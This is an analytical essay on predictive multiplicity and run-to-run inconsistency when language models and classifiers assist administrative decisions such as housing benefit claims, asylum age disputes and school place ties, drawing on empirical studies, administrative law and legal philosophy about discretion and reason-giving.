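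Copies of a larger network disagreed with each other less when the larger network was also more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, a larger version of one design raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On abdominal scans, neither figure changed by more than a point, but 5.4% of the images moved between the stable and unstable groups. A council that upgraded its classifier could change which claimants received arbitrary decisions without changing the total number of such decisions.

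### Ranking people who need a home

Language models can give different answers from one run to the next, as well as from one model to another. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how two models prioritize homeless households for scarce housing support, a decision that officials in St. Louis regularly face. The researchers used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They repeatedly showed a model two households, asked which should have priority, and combined the answers into a ranking. Then they ran the whole procedure again.

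They compared the two rankings using a correlation that equals 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For one model, DeepSeek 7B, the correlation was 0.48 for single adults but 0.03 for young people, so a teenager near the top of the first list might have been anywhere on the second. For the other model, Llama 3 8B, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.25. Each run compared a random selection of about 40% of the possible pairs, which may explain some of the change. The rankings were also almost unrelated to St. Louis's official vulnerability scores.

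Both models were small by current standards, with seven and eight billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training). The researchers chose them because the confidential records could not leave their own computers. A simpler test used published data, so they could use larger models, including GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They asked eight models about ten pairs of households, ten times per pair, and each model mostly gave the same answer about a given pair.

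Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured the effect of model size more directly. They asked each model the same general-knowledge questions ten times and counted it as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B was consistent on 79% of questions and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 98%. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 50% and 94%.

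The homelessness results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026. They are more relevant to an authority that, like the researchers, wants to keep sensitive files on its own machines and can afford only a small model.

### Hard legal questions and easy ones

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew their 500 legal questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. Each question summarised the facts and the best arguments for both sides in about 665 words, with the names changed. The researchers put every question to each model 20 times at temperature 0 and called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different side.

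| Model | Unstable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

They also tried o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering and does not let users set the temperature. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions.

These percentages do not mean that half of Gemini's answers would change on a second try. If a model picks one side 95% of the time, two runs would agree in 90.5% of cases, but 20 runs would include at least one contrary answer 64% of the time. The questions were also exceptionally hard, since experienced judges had disagreed about all of them, and most housing benefit claims are much easier.

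Newer models do better on more routine legal work, though not perfectly. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked several models 30 questions, 24 times each, about whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. Twelve of the requests for each question were identical, and the other twelve varied which other statements appeared alongside and which answers the model had to give. The researchers interleaved the two kinds of request.

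| Model | Same answer in 12 identical requests | Same answer in 12 varied requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

In an earlier round with varied requests, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer every time on 28 of the 30 questions, but on six of those that answer was wrong. Two small Qwen 3.5 models answered consistently on only 19 and 20 questions. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results suggest that small models are still the least consistent.

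Tests outside the law give comparable figures. *Jagged Judges*, a 2026 study from Meta, had nine leading models grade items likely to cause uncertainty, including possibly toxic text. Depending on the model, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the request, added meaningless characters or swapped the order of two arguments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%.

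Current models can be very steady where the law gives a definite answer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on five immigration rules with clear-cut conditions, such as a minimum income or a filing deadline. Each case was run 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Adding an emotional story to the file shifted outcomes by 0.8 percentage points on average, and six of the eight models showed no shift.

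In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law should govern a claim arising from a car accident, and the experimenters varied the legal rule, the place of the accident and how sympathetic each party seemed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, which is barely better than chance with only two states to choose from.

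This comparison counts against the idea that people decide more consistently than machines. Posner and Saran caution, however, that some judges may have been using the flexibility that one of the two legal tests allowed, rather than making mistakes. The experiment also covered only eight versions of a single dispute.

Repeated runs can also hide a defect, because a system may give the same wrong answer every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on eligibility rules. All three work for Aethis, a company that sells a rule-based alternative to such models. Leading models correctly answered all 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement in UK immigration law. But on an invented statute with exceptions to exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 scenarios wrong in March 2026, each time rejecting an applicant who qualified. When the researchers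 ran those seven scenarios ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. By April, under the same model name, only about one of the 68 was still wrong.

Switching to another provider's model can change more verdicts than running the same model again. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six current models applied written rules to Korean support conversations. The study measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A model's agreement with itself over three runs ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, while agreement between models from different providers averaged 0.55 with rules in Korean and 0.71 with rules in English. Agreement between providers rose to 0.64 and 0.78 respectively when the models had to write out their reasons before giving a verdict, but the choice of model still affected many verdicts.

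### Why a steady score can hide changing answers

A system can be equally accurate in two tests on the same cases and still decide some of them differently. Suppose a council's system handles 1,000 claims. It always gets 900 right, and the other 100 are so close that its answer to each is effectively a coin toss. It will get about 950 right in any run, and its accuracy will nearly always fall between 94% and 96%. Yet about 50 of the close claims will change from "grant" to "refuse" or the reverse between one run and the next. Accuracy barely changes because the new mistakes roughly cancel out the corrections.

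A system's individual answers can change while its overall accuracy stays about the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra for all 17 answers about a contract instead of one, seven of its 90 answers changed. Three went from wrong to right, three from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another, so the total stayed at 75 correct. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered half the questions inconsistently, but its accuracy at temperature 1 typically varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs.

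Equally good systems disagree mostly about borderline cases, because small changes can only reverse a close result. Suppose retraining the council's classifier typically moves a claim's score by up to 0.15. The retired man's tenancy, which scores 0.62, could end up on either side of the 0.5 threshold. A claim that scores 0.97 would stay well above it. Singh and Castillo checked this by measuring how far each inmate's score was from the threshold. Their scorecards agreed almost perfectly about inmates far from it and disagreed mostly about those close to it.

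An authority cannot rely on repeated runs of one model to identify the borderline cases that should go to an official, because a case can be borderline for one model and not for another. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found only 24 questions on which all three of their main models were unstable. About 12 would be expected by chance, so the models shared some difficulties, but most of the instability was specific to one model.

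A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave different weight to the arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was no more extensive than necessary, and the answers differed on that point. Different runs could also reach opposite conclusions on the retired man's claim. One might emphasise the low rent and the missing agreement, and another the £60 he pays each week, and both could cite the right regulation and get every fact correct.

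## When are several outcomes equally valid?

Suppose the officer puts the retired man's claim through a language model twice. One answer recommends paying him, the other recommends refusing, and she can find no legal mistake in either. The conflict shows that the claim is hard, but it doesn't make both outcomes valid or let her choose between them. Under the housing benefit regulations, she has to refuse if the tenancy is not on a commercial basis, and if it is, she can't refuse on that ground.

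In other cases the law does permit both. Conflicting outputs can arise in four situations that look the same on an official's screen but need different responses:

| Situation | Example | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful choice | An inspector finds rotten fruit in a shop and may fine the owner or close the shop | Reasons for preferring one measure in this case |
| Uncertain answer | A young asylum seeker says he is 17, and the council thinks he is an adult | More evidence about his age |
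| Exact tie | Two children live the same distance from a school with one place left | A tie-breaking rule |
| Conflicting aims | One plan for car chargers serves more drivers, another reaches poorer districts | A policy decision about how much each aim matters |

### Choosing a measure and applying a vague word

In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, Covilla (2024) imagines a local rule on fruit sellers. If the health authority finds rotten fruit, it must choose the best of several measures, such as closing the shop, fining the owner or publicising the matter in the local newspaper. An official applying this rule must first judge whether some soft, brown pears count as "rotten", a word the rule does not define, and then judge which measure is best.

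German lawyers keep these two steps apart and call the choice of measure *Ermessen*, usually translated as discretion. *Scope and limits of the margin of appreciation exercised by administrative judges* (2025), a speech from the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, describes it as weighing the circumstances of a case to choose the legal consequence. A judge may check whether the authority erred in exercising its discretion, but may not substitute the measure she would have preferred.

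A fine and a closure can therefore both be lawful for the same shop, but the official still needs a reason for her choice, for example that the owner ignored two earlier warnings. Durner (2021), in *Ermessen und Beurteilungsspielräume der Verwaltung*, explains that sometimes only one lawful option remains, either because a fundamental right requires a particular measure or because the authority has bound itself through its own practice and must treat people equally. If the health authority has always fined first-time offenders, it cannot close one first-time offender's shop without a reason to treat that owner differently. Software that fined one seller and closed the next on identical facts would breach the duty of equal treatment, even if each measure was lawful by itself.

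The other German term, *Beurteilungsspielraum*, means room for judgement in deciding whether a vague legal term applies. *Unbestimmte Rechtsbegriffe und Beurteilungsspielraum* (Mohr Siebeck, 2025) notes that legislators use vague terms because they cannot regulate every dispute in detail. Durner's example of a vague term is the "reliability" that German law expects of people who run a business. Authorities rarely get room for judgement in applying such terms. The constitution guarantees full judicial protection, so only one interpretation can normally match the statute, and the courts decide which.

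The exceptions include the marking of examinations, some decisions by independent expert bodies, and certain forecasts that depend on political or economic conditions. Judges also limit their review when applying the law depends on a question that scientists have not settled. If biologists have no accepted method for estimating how many protected birds a wind turbine will kill, a court cannot supply one. According to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's speech, the court then asks only whether the authority's assumptions are tenable.

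Italian lawyers use the term technical discretion for some of the same problems. Palazzo, in *Intelligenza artificiale e scelte amministrative*, defines it as applying vague legal terms with the help of scientific or specialist knowledge, without weighing competing interests. One example is deciding whether an agreement between companies restricts competition. Economists may disagree about the answer, but they are not choosing the result they would like. Many Italian scholars think such judgements are so complex and open to dispute that courts should not fully replace them with their own.

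Palazzo suggests that good enough software could turn some of these disputed judgements into nearly certain findings. Checking for predictive multiplicity would test this. If equally accurate models disagree about whether an agreement restricts competition, at least some of their findings are still far from certain.

Canadian courts apply a general test of reasonableness. McCann (2023) explains in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that a decision must rest on "an internally coherent and rational chain of analysis" and be justifiable on the facts and the law. Several outcomes may pass this test, though in some cases only one does. The test covers the reasoning as well as the result, so an authority that reasons badly can lose in court even if it could have justified the outcome.

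McCann therefore denies that random variation in a system's output amounts to discretion, even if the spread of outputs resembles the spread of decisions that a group of officials would make. He defines discretion as reasoned decision-making that attends to the relevant factors, and a random draw is not based on anything about the fruit shop.

English judges traditionally allow a range of outcomes too. Under the Wednesbury test, named after a 1947 case, a court overturns a decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. But the test does not apply to every question an authority answers.

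### Right answers that are hard to find

The UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009) concerned two young people who had arrived alone in the country, claimed asylum and said they were under 18. Social workers assessed both as adults, which meant the councils did not owe them the accommodation and support that the Children Act provides for children in need. The judges had to decide whether the councils' view of their ages was final.

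Lady Hale separated two questions that arise under the same statute. The first, whether a child is "in need", involves value judgements suitable for social workers. Garden Court Chambers' *Age dispute challenges post A v Croydon in the Supreme Court* quotes her as saying that, within the limits of fairness and the Wednesbury test, this question has "no clear cut right or wrong answers". The second, whether someone is a child, does have a right answer, even if the evidence is too poor for anyone to be sure of it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges must settle the second question if it remains in dispute.

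If a council asked a hundred equally accurate models about one of these young people and 60 classified him as an adult, he would still have only one date of birth. The council would learn more about him from a school record or a relative's testimony than from another hundred models, whose answers would reveal more about the models. If no further evidence exists, the council has to give the best answer it can. A birth certificate found a year later could prove that answer wrong, but no document could prove in the same way that an inspector should have closed a fruit shop instead of fining its owner.

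Better evidence would also help with the retired man's claim. The officer could ask for bank statements to see whether he later paid the arrears, and ask his niece what she would do if he stopped paying altogether. But two officers might agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether £60 a week for a £150 flat, with no written agreement, is a commercial arrangement.

### Do hard cases have right answers?

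The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that some cases have no single right answer because the rules do not determine one. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a toy car or roller skates. Hart called this the open texture of general words. In unclear cases, the judge has to choose, and existing law guides the choice but does not dictate it. On this view, the two officers could reach opposite conclusions about the tenancy without either being mistaken.

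Ronald Dworkin argued that hard cases do have right answers. He thought the law contains principles as well as rules, and that the principles still bind a judge when no rule settles the case. He cited an 1889 case in which a man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. New York's statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who looks for the interpretation that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. In Dworkin's view, the answer Hercules would reach is the right one, and the party it favours is entitled to win, even if ordinary lawyers never agree on what it is.

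Hart's reply appeared in 1994, after his death, as a postscript to a new edition of his book. He admitted that he had said too little about principles, but maintained that they can also conflict or leave a case open. Judges then have to make new law, whether or not they describe it that way.

McCann takes a position between them. He rejects strong discretion, which in Dworkin's words would give an official "the right to make any decision he wishes". But he is willing to say that an official facing a hard case has discretion, provided she reasons by public standards. He also thinks it will often be wrong to say that either party had a right to win.

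Legal systems have had to choose a working answer even though philosophers haven't settled the question. German courts treat most vague terms as if Dworkin were right and enforce one interpretation. According to Covilla, Spanish lawyers still disagree about whether such terms can have more than one correct application.

If Dworkin is right, one of the officer's two conflicting outputs is wrong about the tenancy, however well argued it is. If Hart is right, both might be acceptable, provided that each rests on reasons that the regulations allow. But Hart's argument concerns cases that remain open after someone has examined the rule and the facts. The officer can't infer that the law leaves the question open just because a model gave conflicting answers, since models also do this on questions with clear answers.

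### Exact ties

Outcomes can tie exactly even when every fact is certain and the rule is clear. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving an integer linear program, a mathematical method that authorities can use to find the best combination of yes-or-no decisions within fixed limits. A school has three places left and five children want them, including twins who will only come together. The school can admit the three other children, or the twins and any one of the others. All four solutions fill every place, so the program scores them equally.

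The researchers ran this problem on Gurobi and CPLEX, two widely used commercial programs, with default settings. Both always admitted the three single children, whatever order the researchers entered the data in. The twins could never get in, although nobody had decided to exclude them. Both programs are repeatable, so the council would see the same allocation every time and might never learn that three others were just as good.

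A council that knows about the tie needs a rule for breaking it. Drawing one of the four solutions with equal probability may be unfair, because the twins would have a 75% chance of admission and each of the others only 50%. Demeulemeester and colleagues suggest a weighted draw, in which the solution that admits the three single children has a 40% chance and each of the three that include the twins has a 20% chance, so that every child has a 60% chance of a place. They also warn about programming shortcuts that save computing time by discarding some of the tied solutions. These can take away a child's chance of a place before anyone sees that there was a tie.

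English councils publish rules for simpler ties. Under Hertfordshire County Council's *Tiebreak (distance)*, if two applicants live at exactly the same distance from a school, the one with the lower random number gets the place. If they live in the same block of flats, the applicant with the lower door number gets it, because that flat is probably nearer the ground floor and therefore the school. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Random allocation procedure for 2026 to 2027* requires three people to carry out the draw, including an independent person who makes the selection.

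These rules let a council explain its decision even though neither child had a stronger claim. The *School Admissions Code* (2021), which binds state-funded schools in England, requires fair, clear and objective criteria and says that parents should easily understand how schools allocate places. Telling the twins' parents that the council had used CPLEX's default settings would not meet that standard. The council would also need to set the rule before seeing the names, because otherwise an official could choose one that favoured a particular child.

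A tie is real only if the criteria already include everything that matters. Demeulemeester and colleagues assume that the decision-maker considers all the tied solutions equally desirable. If one twin needed this school's facilities for a disability and the program ignored that fact, the council should correct the criteria rather than break the tie. A language model also does not create a legal tie by giving "grant" and "refuse" almost the same probability, because those probabilities do not measure the strength of the claim.

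### Conflicting aims

Palazzo discusses a city that uses software and current consumption data to decide where to put charging points for electric cars. The software would favour wealthier districts, because more people there already own electric cars. Residents of poorer districts would then find it harder to switch. The city may want both to meet existing demand and to help poorer residents, but the best plan for one aim may be bad for the other.

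With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Plan | Current drivers served | Households reached in poorer districts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 |
| B | 600 | 400 |
| C | 500 | 300 |

The city can discard plan C, because plan B does better on both aims. The choice between A and B depends on how the city weighs those aims. If a household reached counts as much as a driver served, both plans score 1,000. If it counts twice as much, B wins by 1,400 to 1,100, and if it counts half as much, A wins by 950 to 800.

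With equal weights, a program would report a tie between A and B. But drawing lots would be strange, since the plans would affect the city very differently, and the tie exists only because someone decided to count one household the same as one driver. More data on traffic or incomes would improve the figures in the table but wouldn't show which weight is right. The councillors in the Dover case faced a similar conflict when they weighed new homes against a protected landscape.

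Palazzo, drawing on earlier Italian scholarship, argues that no formula can replace this kind of weighing. Calculation works well when an authority pursues a single, fully defined interest, or several interests that it can rank on a common scale. In his view, software may then find the best plan, but choosing the aims and deciding how much each one matters is a political task.

In kidney exchange, a tie can turn into a conflict of aims. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, so hospitals match them with other patients' donors. Hospitals usually aim for the largest possible number of transplants, and several sets of matches may achieve it. Choosing among those sets only requires a tie-breaking rule. But Demeulemeester and colleagues' method can also include solutions slightly worse than the best. If a hospital uses it to give patients more equal chances and performs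 one fewer transplant as a result, it has made a policy choice about how to weigh equality against the number of transplants.

### Equally accurate models, unequally valid answers

Lockfisch and colleagues called medical models "equally valid" when they could not tell the models' performance apart. They concluded that choosing one of them is effectively arbitrary, which undermines the justification for its predictions. But models can be equally valid without their answers about a particular person being equally valid, as a simple count shows.

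Suppose a council tests two classifiers on 1,000 old housing benefit claims to which it knows the right answers. Each classifier gets 900 right, and they disagree about 80 claims. Each claim has only two possible answers, one of them right, so exactly one classifier is wrong about each of the 80. Because the classifiers are equally accurate, each must be wrong about 40 of these. Both are wrong about another 60 claims. Whichever classifier the council chose, it would make 100 mistakes on these claims, but the choice would determine who was affected by 40 of them. If the retired man's claim resembles the disputed ones, one of the two answers would still be unlawful for him.

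Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue more cautiously that if good models conflict sharply over one person, the models probably cannot make a reliable prediction about that person at all. They want developers to measure this conflict for each individual and report it to the system's users, so that users can judge whether to rely on the output.

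This advice is sensible when a right answer exists, as with the tenancy or the asylum seeker's age, although agreement between models does not prove that they are right, as the 60 shared mistakes show. The advice fits discretionary choices less well. Models trained on past inspections might give different answers about whether to close a fruit shop because the inspectors disagreed, and either decision might be lawful.

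*Systemizing Multiplicity*, a 2025 review, makes the opposite mistake to the medical study. It describes law as a field that typically involves single, high-stakes decisions "with no equivalent alternatives". That is true of the tenancy but not of the fruit shop, where the legislator deliberately provided alternatives.

Accuracy also depends on what the developers count as correct. Singh and Castillo tested their scorecards against a record of which former prisoners had reoffended. Even perfect predictions of reoffending would not settle whether a particular risk justifies refusing parole. A benefits classifier tested against officers' past decisions, rather than verified answers, could also score well by repeating their mistakes. If the officers had wrongly refused every tenancy between relatives, a classifier that did the same would score 100% on those cases. For the fruit shop, the score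 would measure only how closely the software matched earlier inspectors' decisions.

Choosing between two equally accurate models can even mean choosing between conflicting aims. Suppose that the first classifier refuses all 80 disputed claims and the second grants them all. Because they are equally accurate, the first would wrongly refuse 40 people and the second would wrongly pay the other 40. The council could not choose between them on accuracy, so it would have to decide whether it is worse to leave a pensioner without help with his rent or to pay someone who does not qualify.

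## Can a decision be justified if the system might have decided otherwise?

Suppose the officer accepts the output that recommends refusing the retired man's claim, and sends him a letter based on it. The letter contains case-level reasons, meaning reasons that explain and justify the outcome for one person: his rent is low, he has no written agreement, and his niece let the arrears pass. The man then learns that the same system, given the same file, could have recommended paying him. He might object to the letter like this:

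1. Reasons that justify refusing him must support refusal over payment.
2. With the same facts and the same rules, the system could have recommended payment.
3. So something other than the facts and the rules tipped the result.
4. Only facts, rules and an assessment of them can count as reasons for an administrative decision.
5. So what tipped the result was not a reason, and the letter does not justify refusing him instead of paying him.

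The man is right that chance made the difference. But a result reached by chance can still be correct, and there may be good reasons for it even if those reasons did not produce it.

### What chance takes away from a reason

It is right to demand reasons that favour the outcome over its alternative in the man's claim, because the law does not let the council choose whether to pay him. The officer has to explain why the tenancy fails the test, not just show that refusal was a reasonable option.

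In a discretionary case, an authority could reply that its reasons need only show the outcome to be permissible. An inspector who may fine a shopkeeper or close the shop does not have to prove that a fine was the only possible answer. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, discuss a version of this reply by the law professors Gersen and Vermeule. When the facts do not favour one option over another, an agency may fall back on second-order reasons, such as the need for a quick decision, which concern how to decide rather than the merits of each option. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that such an agency wrongs nobody by leaving out first-order reasons, which concern the merits, because it has none left to give.

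That reply works only after someone has compared the options and found the reasons evenly balanced. Conflicting outputs from a model do not show that the reasons are balanced. A permissible option is also not always enough, because the authority in Covilla's fruit-seller example must choose the best measure and treat first offenders alike.

Whether the system "could have" recommended payment depends on what the council holds fixed. If the seed is fixed, a second run would give the same answer, but another equally accurate model might still have given the opposite one. Cooper and colleagues, in their paper on non-determinism, suggest a more useful test: whether the training process is robust enough to justify using any of the models it might produce, so that a model's behaviour does not depend on an accident of hardware or software.

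The facts in the man's file still matter when a random draw settles the result. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 1 run out of 100 for a tenant who pays the market rent under a written agreement, but in 70 out of 100 for this man, who pays a low rent and has no written agreement. Those facts explain why refusal was likely, but not why the council refused him and paid a neighbour with an identical file, because the two cases differed only in the draw.

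A good reason does not stop being good because the decision-maker might have missed it. A tired officer could easily make a mistake when adding up a claimant's income, but if her total is correct, it justifies the award. Sarid and Ben-Zvi distinguish three things that people often call a reason. In their example, someone with lactose intolerance turns down a piece of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. Her belief gives her a motivating reason, a consideration that she found convincing and acted on. She has no normative reason, which would be a fact that counts against eating the cake. A causal explanation would describe what happened in her brain, and would neither support nor undermine her choice.

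The council may be in the opposite position. If the tenancy is not commercial, the council has a sound normative reason for refusing, even if a random number affected the outcome. But it may lack a motivating reason, because nobody weighed the rent and the arrears and found them convincing. The man can conclude from the randomness that the letter misdescribes how the council reached its decision, but not that the refusal was wrong. The misdescription matters wherever courts examine the reasons on which an authority actually acted.

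He has a stronger case when the outputs split about evenly. In their study of COMPAS and other datasets, Cooper and colleagues argue that if models from the same training process split evenly over one person, the process does not provide enough confidence to justify either outcome. A council with only the output would then have no grounds for choosing refusal over payment. An officer who had read the bank statements and questioned the niece might have grounds that did not depend on the system's recommendation.

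### Ten runs of one claim

The trouble grows when the reasons vary as well as the outcomes. In this invented test, the officer runs the retired man's claim ten times without changing anything, and the model recommends refusing it seven times:

| Recommendation | Main ground in the output | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | He pays £60 for a flat that would rent for £150 | 3 |
| Refuse | He has no written agreement | 2 |
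| Refuse | His niece let two months of arrears pass | 2 |
| Pay | He owes £60 a week and usually pays it | 3 |

Ten runs are too few to establish that the model favours refusal, even if seven of them end in refusal. A model that was evenly split would produce a margin at least that large, in either direction, about 34% of the time.

The refusals also rested on different grounds, which the total does not show. Suppose that in each refusal only the stated ground counted as sufficient. Then the low rent counted as sufficient in only three of the ten runs, the missing agreement in two, and the arrears in two. The man would lose a vote on the outcome but win a separate vote on every ground. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can also arise on a panel of judges. Unlike the judges' views, however, the views in the table are not held by anyone who could defend them.

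The reasons the man reads will depend on which run the officer happened to use. If the letter mentions only the arrears, he will collect bank statements showing that he later paid what he owed. Those statements would address only two of the seven refusals, so he could rebut the reason in the letter and still lose his claim.

The officer might instead merge the three grounds into one letter. That letter would probably be more persuasive than any of the ten outputs, and a tribunal might well agree that low rent, informality and tolerated arrears together point to a family arrangement. But if no run weighed all three together against the £60 he pays each week, the letter would contain an assessment that neither the model nor the officer has made. She would have to make that assessment herself, though the outputs could help because together they list four considerations worth checking against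 the file.

### Reasons that fit either outcome

A language model can write a fluent letter refusing the man payment and an equally fluent one approving it. The officer can check this by asking for both. If she finds them equally convincing, the quality of the letter she planned to send is no evidence that its conclusion is right.

How closely a model's stated grounds reflect what produced its recommendation depends partly on which it writes first. Grounds written before the recommendation can influence it, but grounds written afterwards cannot. Even grounds written first may omit something that mattered. For example, an applicant's surname or postcode could have made refusal more likely without being mentioned.

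The gap between a decision and its stated reasons is wider when one system decides and another explains. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, imagine software that scores US disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past claims. An applicant might need 100 points to qualify. The software might deduct 50 points if she can walk, but only 25 if she needs a walking frame and cannot go far. With more data, it might deduct 20 points in some of these cases and 30 in others, and add further exceptions until nobody could describe the pattern in words. The agency could then ask a chatbot to write a decision that imitates how officials explained similar cases, and the applicant would learn nothing about the points.

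Pasquale and Malgieri expect such letters to contain invented facts and biased wording, but they think a deeper problem would remain even if engineers fixed both. They call the letters "misleading post hoc constructs", because the program would write them to fit a result that may have had quite different grounds.

The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a more permissive standard, which Pasquale and Malgieri describe as allowing a court to use a program's written rationales if they are indistinguishable from those of expert human judges. This standard tests the writing but not its connection to the result. A model could produce an expert refusal and an expert award for the same claim and pass both times, and a claimant who was refused would still not know why. Pasquale and Malgieri add that the law changes, so a program that passed once would need testing again. They also point out that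 judges sometimes change their minds while writing, which is less likely to happen if they are given a finished text.

The question has become a practical one. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) reports that Nevada's employment department planned to have a Google system analyse the transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals. The system would recommend a ruling and give its reasoning, and a human referee would review both. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

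A referee can make reasons drafted by a model her own if she reads the evidence, tests each ground against it and is prepared to defend the ruling. The letter then states the considerations on which she acted, and the claimant does not need to know how the model produced the first draft. Pasquale rejects the comparison between a model and a law clerk who drafts for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a model predicts the next token. That difference matters less when the referee brings her own understanding to the case. If she signs without it, nobody has considered whether the reasons are good.

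### Justifying the system instead of the decision

Besides the reasons in the individual letter, a council could offer a system-level justification, meaning grounds for using the decision process at all, such as its tested accuracy. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026), which compares how different countries handle automated decisions, describes a shift in this direction. Officials traditionally reason by deduction. If the rule requires a commercial tenancy and this tenancy is not commercial, the council refuses the claim. With a learned system, the output comes first and the authority must work backwards to find a justification. Ferrari Zumbini calls this almost inductive. The authority observes many decisions, checks whether their pattern fits the aims of the law, and corrects the system if it does not.

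She thinks an authority must still make individual decisions understandable, but that studying the pattern of decisions can reveal faults that no single letter would. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm unfairly flagged thousands of people for fraud. By her account, the disproportionate effect on foreigners was visible only in the overall figures, and a judge inferred systematic discrimination from the number and nature of the decisions.

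There is a good argument for judging the process. If officers decide 90% of tenancy claims correctly and a tested system decides 95% correctly, a claimant who knew nothing else before applying would prefer the system. People also accept some automatic decisions with very little explanation. Pasquale gives the example of a video showing a driver running a red light, where a simple description is enough. But the driver can see in the video the fact that makes him liable, while the retired man cannot learn anything about his tenancy from a 95% accuracy rate.

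Evidence about the system serves each of the four purposes of giving reasons only in part:

| Purpose | What evidence about the system provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and contesting | Grounds for challenging the data or the testing | Which fact in his file the man should answer |
| Review by a court | Patterns such as discrimination against a group | Whether the council applied the right test to his tenancy |
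| Disciplining officials | Careful work by those who choose and test the software | Careful thought about his claim |
| Respect for the person | Some assurance that the council took care over its methods | An answer to him in particular |

Sarid and Ben-Zvi focus on respect. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and will not say why, explaining only who appointed her, under which laws, and what she does to avoid bias. This may be true and informative, but they doubt that she has treated the applicant as a rational person who can understand why the state used its power against him. They regard information about how developers designed and trained a system as the same kind of answer.

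A council that relied on accuracy alone would also send everyone the same justification. Out of 1,000 claimants, 950 would receive the right decision and 50 the wrong one, but all 1,000 would be told that the system is right 95% of the time. That average may be badly misleading for someone whose claim the models disagree about. On one dataset, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate of close to 40% for the people their models disagreed about most, compared with 17% for single models across everyone.

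Accuracy might still count as a second-order reason, like the need for a quick decision. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that an agency may rely on second-order reasons when the merits favour no option, but an agency that follows a prediction believes the merits do favour one and cannot say why. Their answer fits a system that always gives the same output. When ten runs split seven to three, the council can hardly claim to know which option the merits favour. Even so, the exception for uncertainty does not apply, because an officer can still assess the rent, the agreement and the arrears, and may be able to settle the question that the software did not.

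Sarid and Ben-Zvi note that if a statute expressly allowed officials to rely on a prediction, an official could easily connect each decision to her legal powers. If the law instead requires her to decide whether a tenancy is commercial, evidence about the software does not show that she has done so. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also accept that quicker and more accurate services will often be worth losing part of the explanation, but they want authorities to take that loss into account.

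The sociologist Max Weber thought modern people live in a disenchanted world, where they believe they could find out how things work if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also argue that if many public decisions rest on predictions nobody can explain, citizens may come to experience the state as mysterious again. They present this as a possible danger and do not try to measure it.

Giving up written reasons for speed looks best when the decision helps the applicant. Pasquale and Malgieri cite a year of US disability claims in which 36% of about 1.04 million applicants succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so over 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. They would let an agency use scores to pay a small share of urgent and obvious claims at once, without written reasons, as an emergency exception. They would never let it use automation to refuse a plausible claim. Chance could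 then affect how soon someone got paid, but an official would still consider every claim the software passed over. The agency would also pay a few people who do not qualify, such as an applicant who has a listed illness but also a job that rules her out.

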